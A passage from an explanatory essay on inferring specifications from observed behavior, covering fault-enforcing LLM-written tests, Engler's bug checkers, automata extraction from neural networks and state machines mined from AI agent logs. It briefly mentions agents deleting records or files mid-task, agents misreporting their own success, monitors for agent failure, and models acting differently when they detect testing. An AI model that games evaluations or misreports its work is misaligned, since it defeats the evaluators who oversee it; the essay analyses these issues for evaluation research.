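4. The recovered specification therefore cannot show that any behavior in those runs was wrong.

Staats and colleagues come to the same conclusion. They call it impossible to extract perfectly what a program should do from what it does.

### Where the argument fails

Daikon and L* never keep a rule or model that contradicts an observed run. Miners that discard rare patterns, such as the one by Ammons and colleagues, can produce a rule that some of their training traces violate. If one trace in a thousand leaves a socket open, such a miner can learn that programs close their sockets and then flag that trace. This works only while the fault is rare; in the X11 experiment, too many programs broke the rule for the miner to find it.

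The third step is correct, but the recovered specification may still contain a clue that the behavior is wrong. Suppose the absolute-value procedure returns 7 for −7,000, and the recorded runs include this input. Daikon would drop the rule that the result for a negative number is −*x* but keep weaker rules, such as the result never being below 0. A reader who knows what an absolute value is would notice the missing rule. Similarly, the programmers who found the array fault in `replace` noticed a weak rule because they had expected a stronger one.

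The fourth step applies only to the observed runs. A new run can violate the specification, but the violation may mean only that the behavior is new, as Eclat's many false alarms showed.

The argument therefore holds for faults that are common in the recorded runs, if the evaluator has no other information about the system. Many faults are common in this sense because they occur every time a run includes the input that triggers them. For example, a function that treats 1900 as a leap year does so in every run that includes 1900.

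### Tests that enforce a fault

The same problem arises when language models write tests from existing code. Each test pairs an input with an expected result, and if the model takes that result from the code, the test is a small recovered specification.

The earliest evidence comes from models that are now old. Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024), in *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, showed four models a Java method and a test, and asked whether the test's assertion, the line that states the expected result, was correct. GPT-4o-mini recognized 60 percent of correct assertions when shown the correct code, but only 47 percent when the code contained an injected fault. For DeepSeek V3, the figure fell from 55 to 39 percent. Replacing the names of tests and variables with labels like `test0` and `var0` lowered accuracy by up to 15.4 percentage points, so the models had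 been inferring intent partly from the names.

*Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) gives an example of the problem. A model wrote a test that required the result to be true when it saw correct code, but required the result to be false when it saw a faulty version of the same code.

In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis measured how often this happens in three large Python projects: SciPy (scientific computing), Qiskit (quantum computing) and pandas (data analysis). They took 145 accepted pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code, and made 60,780 small deliberate changes to the new code. They kept the changes that the project's own tests missed but some other test could detect. Each of these represented a mistake that could have entered the project unnoticed.

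The researchers then gave Claude Haiku 4.5 the code from before the pull request and the faulty code from after it, but not the correct version. The model wrote a test to cover the changed lines. The researchers ran each of the 16,416 resulting tests on both the faulty and the correct code and sorted the tests into four classes.

| Class | On the faulty code | On the correct code | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
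|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-revealing | Fails | Passes | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Fault-enforcing | Passes | Fails | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Weak | Passes | Passes | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Invalid | Fails | Fails | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

The generated tests enforced a fault 3.5 to 6.5 times as often as they revealed one. In one SciPy example, the fault reversed a check for a missing optimizer, so an ordinary call raised an error. The generated test requires that error, so it passes now and will fail when someone fixes the fault.

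### The acceptance rule

This result arises partly because such tools keep a test only if it passes on the code they were given. A fault-revealing test fails on that code by definition, so every test they keep is either weak or fault-enforcing. The model also had up to six turns to revise a failing test, and a revision can replace a correct expectation with one that matches the fault.

Charoosaei and colleagues could count fault-revealing tests only because they kept the tests that still failed after the last turn, which ordinary tools discard. If they had discarded them too, 21 percent of the accepted tests for SciPy, 11 percent for Qiskit and 29 percent for pandas would have enforced a fault.

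One suggestion is that tools report a failing test as a possible fault instead of repairing or discarding it. This would help, but most of the reports would be false alarms. In the experiment, only 11 to 14 percent of the tests that failed on the faulty code revealed the fault, and the rest were invalid. The share would probably be lower in practice, because every program in the experiment contained a fault.

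The researchers also followed 2,480 pairs of a fault and the test enforcing it through up to 49 later pull requests, inserting the same fault into each later version of the code. At the end, 83 to 91 percent of the tests still enforced their fault. Nearly all the others dropped out because someone had rewritten the code containing the fault. The test came to detect the fault in only seven pairs, each time because later code happened to crash. This persistence suggests that ordinary development won't remove such tests, though it is not surprising, since nobody had changed the fault or the test. The projects' own tests eventually caught the fault for 36 percent of the pairs in SciPy, but only 6 percent in Qiskit and 8 percent in pandas.

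These percentages may not apply to real projects. The faults were artificial and some were unrealistic, the experiment used a single, fairly small model, and it simulated a developer who accepts every test without reading it. A stronger model might write fewer fault-enforcing tests, but under the acceptance rule, no model could add a fault-revealing test to the project.

### Tests written from a description

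An alternative is to hide the code from the model that writes the tests. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) had five language models write tests under two conditions. In the first, the model had a faulty program in its conversation history, as if it had just written it. In the second, it started a fresh session with only the task description. The tests detected about 14 percent of the faults in the first condition and 25 percent in the second. In a related experiment, giving a model both the description and the code worked hardly better than giving it the code alone, apparently because the models relied on the code once they could see it.

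The study also distinguishes triggering a fault from detecting it. A test *triggers* a fault if its input makes the faulty program behave differently from the correct one. It *detects* the fault if it also fails on the faulty program and passes on the correct one. Tests written from the description alone detected the most faults but often triggered the fewest. So seeing the code may help a model choose inputs that trigger faults, but it makes the model more likely to accept the wrong output. The researchers did not measure the correctness of the assertions directly, but neither the number of tests nor the share of code they executed explained the difference.

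*How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) splits the work in a similar way. The researchers first find inputs on which a faulty program differs from a correct one. A model then adds the expected result, using only the description.

Ma and Eisty (2026), in *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, studied the second half of this work, writing an oracle from a requirement. They compared the faulty and repaired code for ten real bugs in a Java library and wrote a requirement for each, describing the correct behavior in ordinary language. Five models wrote oracles from these requirements without seeing the code or any examples. Ma and Eisty checked how often each oracle agreed with their own reading of the requirement and how often it agreed with the actual program.

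| Model | Agreement with the requirement | Agreement with the program |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 88.9% | 85.9% |
| Llama-3 | 87.0% | 84.6% |
| Qwen-3 | 83.8% | 80.8% |
| Gemma-3n | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 66.2% | 64.4% |

Four of the five models followed the requirement more closely than the program. The differences look small, but none could have exceeded 4.2 points, because the researchers' own oracle agreed with the program in 95.8 percent of cases. The study covered only ten bugs, so it is a pilot. The models did worst on a rule about counting decimal digits to choose a number type, and none of them handled it well.

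Ma and Eisty wrote the requirements from the repairs, so someone had already worked out the correct behavior. An evaluator with no documentation can't do this, but even a rough description may help. In a 2026 study by Konstantinou and colleagues, tests based on deliberately vague or incomplete task descriptions still detected 11 to 14 percentage points more faults than tests written with the code in view. An evaluator who can get a few sentences from a user about the system's purpose should probably write down the expected results before looking at what the system does.

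### Six sources of a standard

Without a description, an evaluator needs another standard to compare the behavior with. The table lists six possible sources of such a standard and the faults each one misses.

| Source | What the evaluator compares | Faults it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction within the system | Two parts of the system that rest on opposite assumptions | Mistakes that are the same everywhere |
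| Majority practice | A rare case and the usual one | Faults in most cases, or in code with few similar cases |
| Another implementation | Two programs that do the same job | Faults that both share |
| An earlier version | Behavior before and after a change | Faults older than the change |
| General requirements | Behavior and a rule for almost any program, such as "does not crash" | Wrong results without a visible failure |
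| Human judgment | Behavior and a person's idea of its purpose | Whatever the person overlooks or misunderstands |

### Contradictions in the code

Engler, Chen and colleagues (2001), in *Bugs as Deviant Behavior*, used the first two sources to find hundreds of bugs in the Linux and OpenBSD operating systems. They inferred what programmers believed when writing the code and looked for conflicts among these beliefs.

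A *MUST belief* is one that the code directly implies. For example, code that follows a pointer, which holds the address of some data in memory, implies that the programmer believed the pointer was not null. A null pointer holds no valid address, so following one usually crashes the system. If the code checks whether a pointer is null, the programmer must have thought it could be.

One Linux driver checks whether the pointer `card` is null. If it is, the driver prints an error message that includes a number stored at `card`, which it can't read because the pointer is null. The check and the read contradict each other, so at least one of them is a mistake, and Engler and colleagues can report the error without knowing whether `card` is ever null in practice.

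As it moves through the code, their checker keeps a set of beliefs about each pointer. The set can contain "null", "not null", both or neither. After the code checks whether a pointer is null, the set contains "null" on one branch and "not null" on the other. If the code then follows the pointer on the "null" branch, the checker reports a contradiction. A null check after the code has followed the pointer is also suspicious, since it is either unnecessary or too late.

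Another checker looked for security holes in Linux and OpenBSD. When a program passes an address to the operating system, the operating system must use special routines to access it, because a malicious program could otherwise crash the machine or take control of it. The code did not consistently mark which pointers came from programs, so the checker looked for pointers that were sent to one of these routines in one place and followed directly in another. Such code is inconsistent about whether the pointer came from a program. The checker found 35 of these errors.

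This method assumes that programmers want their code to be safe and don't write pointless checks. It misses consistent mistakes. If a programmer wrongly treats an outside address as safe every time the code uses it, there is no contradiction to find.

### Majority practice

A *MAY belief* is one that the code suggests but that could be a coincidence. If a program calls `lock`, changes a variable and calls `unlock`, the programmer may believe that the lock keeps two parts of the program from changing the variable at once, or the change may just happen to fall between the two calls.

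Engler and colleagues treat every such belief as true, count how often the code follows it, and rank the violations by

*z*(*n*, *e*) = (*e*/*n* − *p*₀) / √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)/*n*),

where *n* is the number of cases, *e* the number that follow the rule, and *p*₀ the expected share, usually 0.9. The score measures how far the observed share lies above or below 90 percent, in standard errors.

In one of their examples, the code uses a variable *a* four times, three of them under the lock. It uses *b* three times, once under the lock. The scores are

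*z*(4, 3) = (0.75 − 0.9) / 0.15 = −1.0

*z*(3, 1) = (0.333 − 0.9) / 0.173 = −3.3.

The unprotected use of *a* therefore ranks above the two unprotected uses of *b*. Both scores are low because the cases are few. If 99 of 100 uses follow a rule, the score is 3.0, and if 999 of 1,000 do, it is 10.4. A person starts at the top of the list and stops when false alarms become too frequent. This makes a long list tolerable even if most of the inferred rules are false, as Le Goues and Weimer found them to be for Engler's ECC miner.

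The table gives the results of the main checkers. The first two look for contradictions, and the other three use the ranking.

| Type of error | Bugs | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictory or redundant checks for null | 205 | 40 |
| Direct use of an address from a program | 35 | 19 |
| Failure to check a result that programmers usually check | 195 | 37 |
| Use of memory after releasing it | 23 | 11 |
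| Omission of the second call in a pair, such as `unlock` after `lock` | 23 | 11 |

The researchers were not Linux or OpenBSD developers and could have misjudged some of these cases. They reported almost all the bugs to the developers, and many of the reports led to fixes.

The ranking fails if most of the code is wrong, and copying can make a mistake common. Programmers had pasted one late null check into 20 places, and code with a missing `unlock` into five drivers. The MUST method could still find the late checks because each contradicted the code around it. With many more copies, a statistical method could have mistaken them for normal practice.

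Engler and colleagues read source code instead of observing runs, so they could examine error-handling code that rarely executes and drivers for devices they didn't own. They point out that Daikon, which depends on observed runs, had found very few errors. An evaluator without access to the source code can't use their method.

An evaluator could still apply majority practice to a learned model. In the example server's three-state model, six transitions produce "err", and five of them leave the state unchanged. The sixth bypasses the login. Six cases are too few for a reliable statistic, and the exception might be deliberate, but it is an obvious transition to ask about.

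### Other implementations and earlier versions

Linux contains many implementations of the same interface because every driver has to provide certain functions. Engler and colleagues found 55 "write" functions that treated their second argument as an address from outside the kernel and two that used it directly, which was a bug in both cases. But an implementation that differs from the others can also be correct, as with the TLS library whose unusual message order was deliberate.

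A language model's memory of similar programs can serve as a second implementation. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution*, Haroon, Khan and Gulzar (2026) altered the behavior of programs from a public collection by changing a single line. One program counts the different strings in a list, and the altered version skips the last string. GPT-5.2 saw only the altered version, but it wrote a test that expected the original program's answer, 10, instead of the altered program's answer, 9. Across eight models, about 20 percent of the tests written for altered programs failed on those programs, and more than 99 percent of those failing tests passed on the originals.

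Haroon and colleagues regard this as a weakness because they wanted tests that matched the current code. It could help an evaluator looking for faults, since the expected result came from somewhere other than the program under test. But the model has no information about whether someone changed the program on purpose. Its training data would also contain nothing about an unusual controller that only one factory uses.

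Earlier versions are easier to obtain. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes two methods for generating tests that pass on the existing code and fail on a proposed change. In the more successful one, a language model infers the purpose of the change from its code, title and summary, and lists mistakes the programmer could have made. The system creates versions with these mistakes, writes tests that detect them, and runs the tests on the real change. This method found a failing test for 7.9 percent of changes, compared with 4 percent for a simpler method that treats the whole change as a fault.

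A failing test shows only that the behavior changed. In one study, after automatic filters had removed likely false alarms, researchers asked 41 engineers whether the change in behavior was intended. Eight confirmed a bug, and four of these bugs would have caused serious failures. Dismissing a false alarm took only a few minutes. Tests of this kind miss any fault that was already in the earlier version, because both versions behave the same way.

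### General requirements

Some behavior, such as a crash, is wrong in almost any program, and looking only for exceptions worked well in the comparison by d'Amorim and colleagues. But this method misses wrong results that look normal. The leap-year function doesn't crash when it returns "true" for 1900, and neither does the example server when it accepts data without a login.

Metamorphic testing, one of the techniques that Barr and colleagues cover, can reveal some of these faults. The tester changes an input in a way that should have a known effect on the output. A number and its negative have the same absolute value, so if an absolute-value procedure returns 7 for −7,000 and 7,000 for 7,000, the tester can tell that at least one result is wrong without knowing which. But someone must know that the two results should match, and the test would still pass if the procedure returned 7 for both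 inputs.

### Human judgment

Nearly every method described here ends with a person deciding whether a report is a real fault. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested this ability in 86 Python programmers. The programmers judged correct assertions with 74 percent accuracy and incorrect ones with 49 percent, but were about equally confident in both cases. Plain-language explanations did not help overall. The students who judged Daikon's properties for Staats and colleagues had similar trouble.

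Kaufman and Murali's programmers had to work out whether a general statement about some code was true. Becker and colleagues gave engineers at Meta an easier question by showing them one specific difference in behavior and asking whether it was intended. An evaluator could likewise show a user one surprising run of the system, which is probably easier to judge than a list of inferred rules. The user's answer is still limited by how well they understand what the system is for.

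### When restating the behavior is useful

A specification that only restates what a system does is exactly right for some purposes. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) distinguishes catching tests, which are meant to find new faults, from hardening tests, which protect existing behavior against later changes and should pass when written. Staats and colleagues describe the same use for inferred invariants, which engineers extract from one version of a program and check against the next. A company replacing an old controller also needs an accurate record of the old behavior.

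Even a fault-enforcing test can do this job, since its failure correctly indicates that the behavior changed. But a developer who has just fixed the fault may take the failure as evidence that the fix was wrong. A developer who knows that the expected value came from running old code is less likely to make this mistake than one who thinks a colleague chose it deliberately. Teams that keep such tests should therefore record where each expected value came from. Charoosaei and colleagues also recommend comparing these values with the specification or the description of the change before accepting a test.

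## Can the behavior of AI agents and neural networks be recovered in this way?

Developers don't write the rules that a neural network follows. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers until it gives the right answers on a large set of examples, and the rules it learns may differ from the ones its developers intended. Researchers have tried to recover these rules with the methods that work for protocols and programs, first from small networks and more recently from records of AI agents at work.

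### Recurrent networks

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and updates a list of numbers, its state vector, after each symbol. After the last symbol, a classifier turns the state vector into "accept" or "reject". *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) used networks of this kind as the teacher for L*.

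Membership queries are easy, since the learner can run the network on any sequence. For equivalence queries, the researchers divided the network's possible state vectors into regions and treated each region as one state, which gave them a second, rougher state machine to compare with L*'s hypothesis. When the two machines disagreed about a sequence, the researchers ran the network on it. Either the hypothesis was wrong and the sequence was a counterexample, or a region was too large and they split it. The process stops when the two machines agree. Their agreement doesn't prove that they match the network, but every counterexample found is genuine.

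The method usually worked when a network had learned a simple language well. In 36 of 54 experiments with randomly generated languages, L* recovered exactly the language behind the training data.

It also exposed networks that only seemed to have learned their language. One network, trained to recognize simple email addresses, classified all 40,000 training examples and 2,000 test examples correctly. The table shows four of the counterexamples that extraction found, each within a few seconds.

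| String | Network's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| `25.net` | Accept | Reject |
| `5x.nem` | Accept | Reject |
| `2hs.net` | Accept | Reject |
| `@@y.net` | Reject | Reject |

The first three are mistakes by the network, since none of them contains an @ sign. The last one refuted L*'s hypothesis at the time, but the network correctly rejected it. A counterexample therefore shows only that the hypothesis was wrong. Weiss and colleagues could tell which counterexamples were also network errors because they knew what an email address looks like. A 400-second random search found no counterexamples except one that the researchers had supplied.

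L* never produced a usable model of this network. After about three minutes it proposed a 134-state machine that did hardly better than chance on the training examples. The attempt still turned up inputs that were useful for testing.

Another network had learned to recognize balanced parentheses from about 44,600 examples, again without mistakes. The learner added one more level of nesting with each counterexample, until the search found an unbalanced sequence that the network accepted. With random sampling, the learner reached only two or three levels.

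### Transformers

Today's language models are transformers, which use all the earlier symbols at once instead of updating a single state vector, so it is less clear what should count as a state. *Automata Extraction from Transformers* (Zhang, Wei and Sun, 2024) first simulates the transformer with a machine that has a continuous state, then applies L* to that machine. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (Adriaensen and Maene, 2024) objects that the result describes the simulating machine rather than the transformer, and uses the numbers just before the transformer's output layer as its state.

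Adriaensen and Maene trained one-layer transformers on simple languages of zeros and ones. For six of the seven languages, L* recovered the right machine in 17 of 18 runs, usually in a fraction of a second. In the other run, the network had apparently failed to learn its language.

The seventh language, Parity, contains the sequences with an odd number of ones. The transformers learned it only for short sequences and on average made their first mistake after about 17 symbols. In two of three runs, L* still returned the correct two-state machine for Parity, presumably because its search for counterexamples had covered only short sequences. At the end of 100-symbol sequences, the extracted machines agreed with the transformers only about half the time. Someone who read the recovered specification without testing longer sequences would wrongly conclude that the network could recognize Parity.

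Training on valid sequences alone produced another kind of error. Some of these languages have a dead-end state, which a sequence enters after a mistake and can never leave. The training data contained no mistakes, so the transformers did not learn this state. Adriaensen and Maene also found that a network that has learned the wrong language can still get a perfect score on sequence accuracy, a common measure.

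None of this comes close to the scale of a modern language model. In *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) work on the theory for larger models. A weighted automaton's transitions carry numbers such as probabilities, so it can describe a system that produces text at random. They prove that a recurrent network can compute a one-layer transformer's attention step, which combines information from earlier symbols, and that a weighted automaton can approximate that recurrent network.

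Agarwal and colleagues' method needs a table with a row and a column for every sequence up to a chosen length. For a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), a table for sequences of just two tokens would have 2.5 billion rows. They have not been able to try the method on a real-world transformer.

### State machines from agent logs

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task step by step, calling tools such as a search engine or a code editor and reading the results. These steps form a much smaller vocabulary than the model's tokens, but active learning is still difficult because, as *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) points out, a conversational agent does not answer membership and equivalence queries. Several recent studies use recorded runs instead.

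The largest of them, *Automata from Agent Traces*, covers twelve public datasets with 184 to 8,337 runs each. The agents wrote code, browsed the web, operated desktop computers and phones, or served customers. The method has four steps:

1. Rules written for each dataset turn every message into an activity symbol, usually the name of the tool that the agent called.
2. The program builds a prefix tree from the resulting sequences.
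3. It merges all states that the same activity leads to. In the sequence user, search, edit, search, execute, the two states after "search" become one, which creates a loop between searching and editing.
4. It deletes any transition that occurred only once in the whole dataset, unless nothing else ever followed that state.

The resulting state machine has one state for each activity, plus a starting state. The datasets have 6 to 42 activities, so the machines have 7 to 43 states. The merging rule makes them this small, and they would be the same size for an agent that behaved chaotically.

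Such a machine records only which activity directly followed which. Suppose a customer-service agent handling a refund request always verifies the customer's identity, then looks up the order, then issues the refund. When a customer only asks about delivery, the agent looks up the order right away and answers. The merged machine permits a lookup followed by a refund with no identity check, although no run contained that sequence. It has lost the rule that a refund requires an identity check, which is probably the rule an evaluator would want most.

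The fourth step can also remove what an evaluator is looking for. If an agent deleted a customer's record once in 2,000 runs, the transition to "delete" would normally vanish from the machine. Even without this step, rare behavior takes many runs to observe. The researchers show that if a system has *r* transitions and each occurs in at least a share *p* of runs, the chance of missing any of them is at most *δ* after

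*N* ≥ (1/*p*) ln(*r*/*δ*)

independent runs. With 51 transitions that each occur in at least 1 percent of runs, 693 runs give a 95 percent chance of seeing them all. If some occur in only one run in 10,000, the number rises to about 69,000.

### Why perfect replay is weak evidence

The researchers tested each machine by replaying runs that they had not used to build it. They measured replay fitness, the share of a run's steps that the machine can follow before it reaches a missing transition. Replay fitness was at least 0.997 on every dataset.

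But a flower model, which accepts any order of events, gets a perfect replay score of 1.000, and one of the researchers' comparison methods produced such a model. On the datasets where they checked, the researchers' own machines rejected every random sequence and at least 99.9 percent of real runs with the steps shuffled. So these machines capture something about order, but the replay score alone doesn't show it.

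Tau2-bench is a set of simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a retailer and a telecom company. The researchers used runs of these tasks by four language models from 2025: GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For each company, they built one machine from all four models' runs, and it replayed each model's runs with a score of 1.000.

This was almost inevitable, because the combined machine contains every transition that occurred at least twice in the runs it was built from, whichever model produced it. A more informative test is to build a machine from one model's runs and replay another model's runs on it. The average score in that test was 0.962 for the airline, 0.972 for the retailer and 0.990 for the telecom company.

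The researchers conclude that the software around a model, including its tools, prompts and tasks, shapes the machine more than the model does. This is plausible. In the airline tasks, for example, the software makes every model that has written to the customer wait for a reply before it can call a tool. But within each set of tasks, the study varied only the model. A full test would also run one model in several different programs and compare the machines.

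If the researchers are right, the machine mostly describes the software, and we can learn little about the model by replaying a run. The symbols record that an agent issued a refund but not to whom or for how much, so a careful model and a careless one can produce the same sequence. In tau2-bench, successful and failed runs yielded machines with the same structure, which differed only in how often the agents took each transition.

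### Predicting which runs fail

Replay fitness could not separate failed runs from successful ones. Its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one, was about 0.50, no better than chance. The researchers did much better with a classifier trained on runs labeled as failed or successful. It used features of each run's path through the machine, such as how often the run visited each state, how many errors occurred there, and how unusual its transitions were.

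| Dataset | States | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Telecom customer service (tau2-bench) | 43 | 0.941 |
| Web browsing (WebArena) | 25 | 0.903 |
| Safety of agents' actions (ATBench) | 15 | 0.894 |
| Coding (SWE-agent) | 25 | 0.799 |
| Desktop tasks (OSWorld) | 27 | 0.774 |
| Synthetic coding tasks (SWE-smith) | 10 | 0.703 |

These are good results, but the machine accounts for only part of them. In a separate comparison on the telecom tasks, neural networks given only simple facts about each run, such as its length and how often each activity occurred, already scored between 0.958 and 0.964. With features from the machine, they scored between 0.967 and 0.970. The machine helped more on the retail tasks, where one network improved from 0.698 to 0.789.

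A simple monitor that could stop a coding agent early raised an alarm, on average, about a third of the way through a run. Its F1 score, which combines missed failures and false alarms, was 0.904. Flagging every run would have scored 0.914, because 84.3 percent of the runs in this dataset failed. A quarter of the way through a run, the AUROC of the machine's features was a modest 0.66.

An evaluator could use such scores to decide which runs to read first. The classifier learned to recognize failure from the benchmarks' labels, so it can't make up for a missing standard of success.

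### An alphabet invented by a language model

Writing rules that turn messages into symbols takes knowledge of each kind of agent. In *ATLAS*, Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues (2026) use a language model for this work. They studied an agent that tests computer security by trying to gain administrator rights on deliberately vulnerable machines. The agent attempted each of 12 machines 20 times, with at most 20 steps per attempt.

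The language model builds the alphabet in three stages. It first reads all the runs for a machine and proposes categories for the agent's actions and for the responses. A response category describes how useful the information was and what it concerned. The model then merges categories that mean the same thing. Finally, it goes through each run again and assigns every step an action category and a response category.

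A state-merging algorithm called Alergia turns these sequences into a Markov chain, a state machine with a probability on each transition. Alergia merges two states if the data show no significant difference in what tends to follow them. Unlike the last-activity rule, it can keep two states with the same label apart when different things happen afterward.

The chain for one machine showed that the agent often produced a malformed command after a certain kind of exploratory step. It also showed that after finding the information it needed, the agent used it immediately in only 30 percent of cases and otherwise kept exploring. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues write that they do not know exactly why. Both patterns would be hard to notice in 20 separate logs, and both suggest situations to test further.

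To test whether the chains contained useful knowledge, the researchers used them to guide smaller language models. Software tracked a small model's position in the chain and suggested one step at a time. A model with 14 billion parameters succeeded in 23 of 60 attempts with this help and one of 60 without it. The chains clearly helped, but part of the gain may have come from the software's stored list of commands that the larger model had often used.

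Twenty runs is a small sample for estimating probabilities. A behavior that occurs in 5 percent of runs has a 36 percent chance of never appearing in 20. The alphabet of step categories is also hard to check. The same language model controlled the agent and sorted its steps into categories, and if it put a harmless action and a dangerous one in the same category, the chain would not show the difference. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues still plan to study whether people find the models understandable and useful.

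### Essential steps from three passing runs

In *Learning Correct Behavior from Examples*, Sharma, Mittal and Hu (2026) aim to judge whether each new run is correct, starting from 2 to 10 runs that someone has already judged correct. In their example, an agent opens a code editor and searches for text, and each state is a screenshot. A program merges screenshots that look nearly the same. In unclear cases, a language model decides whether the difference matters. It should ignore a different timestamp but not a new error message.

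The program then looks for states that every path to the end must pass through, which compiler designers call dominators. In the example, a loading screen appears in only some runs, so it is optional. The start menu, the main window, the search dialog and the results appear in every run, so they are essential. A new run passes if it contains the essential states in the right order and ends in the right state.

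In the experiment, the correct runs came from a computer with a custom extension for the code editor, and the researchers simulated a bug by using a computer without the extension. They built the model from three correct runs and tested it on 25 others, of which 11 were correct, 11 failed because of the simulated bug, and three failed because of an agent mistake. The method classified all 25 correctly as passing or failing, while the agent's own reports of success or failure were right 82.2 percent of the time. The method was less good at finding the cause of a failure, which it identified in eight of the 11 runs with the bug and one of the three with an agent mistake.

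A perfect score on 25 independent runs would still be compatible with a true error rate of up to 11 percent, and these runs were not really independent, because a single missing extension caused most of the failures. Sharma and colleagues call the study preliminary and leave a large-scale evaluation for later.

This design has two weaknesses. If a loading screen appears in 80 percent of correct runs, it will appear in all three training runs about half the time, and the method would then treat it as essential and reject correct runs without it. The second weakness is more serious for safety. Because the method always allows extra steps, it would pass an agent that performed the search correctly but deleted a file along the way.

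The idea still suits an evaluator without documentation, because judging three complete runs is much easier than writing a specification. The operator may have another source of intent, the prompt that contains the agent's standing instructions. *AdaT²* (2026) mentions two tools that use this prompt. IntellAgent generates tests from the policies in the prompt, and AgentPex extracts specifications from it and checks the agent's runs against them.

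### What is harder than in ordinary software

L* needs a deterministic system, but a language model usually chooses each token at random from a probability distribution, so the same request can lead to different actions. The usual remedy for noise is to repeat a query and keep the most common answer, but this would hide the rare behavior that matters most. If an agent deletes the wrong file in one of every 200 runs, the most common answer will not include the deletion. An evaluator would need 598 runs of the same request for a 95 percent chance of seeing the mistake at least once, and would then have to decide what rate of such mistakes is acceptable.

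The inputs are also a problem, because a user can write any sentence to an agent, whereas the example server has only three inputs. Agarwal and colleagues note that a black-box method that guarantees a property for all inputs up to a certain length may have to try nearly all of them. A mapper could reduce sentences to symbols such as "asks for a refund". But if the agent refuses a polite request and gives in to an insistent one, its behavior will look random because the mapper gives both requests the same symbol.

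The choice of symbols, whether made by a person or another model, determines which differences the recovered specification can express. *Automata from Agent Traces* grouped 175 commands in the SWE-agent dataset into seven categories. It also tried a much coarser alphabet that recorded only who had written each message. On four datasets this left at most three symbols, and the AUROC for predicting failure was 0.05 to 0.20 lower than with the finer alphabet. Replay fitness stayed at 0.999 or higher even though the machine had lost important information.

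A recovered specification can also go out of date as soon as a provider replaces the model inside an agent. Comparisons between the four models in tau2-bench suggest how large the effect could be. A classifier trained on one model's runs predicted that model's failures with an average AUROC of 0.877, but the average fell to 0.786 when it predicted other models' failures, and the worst pair scored 0.54. Replay fitness between models averaged more than 0.96, so a replay test would have detected little of this difference.

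Finally, a model may act differently when it detects that it is being tested. The cues it detects would then act as inputs missing from the evaluator's alphabet, and a specification inferred from test runs would describe the model's behavior in tests, which might not match its behavior in actual use. Logs from actual use avoid this problem, but they contain only the situations that users created.
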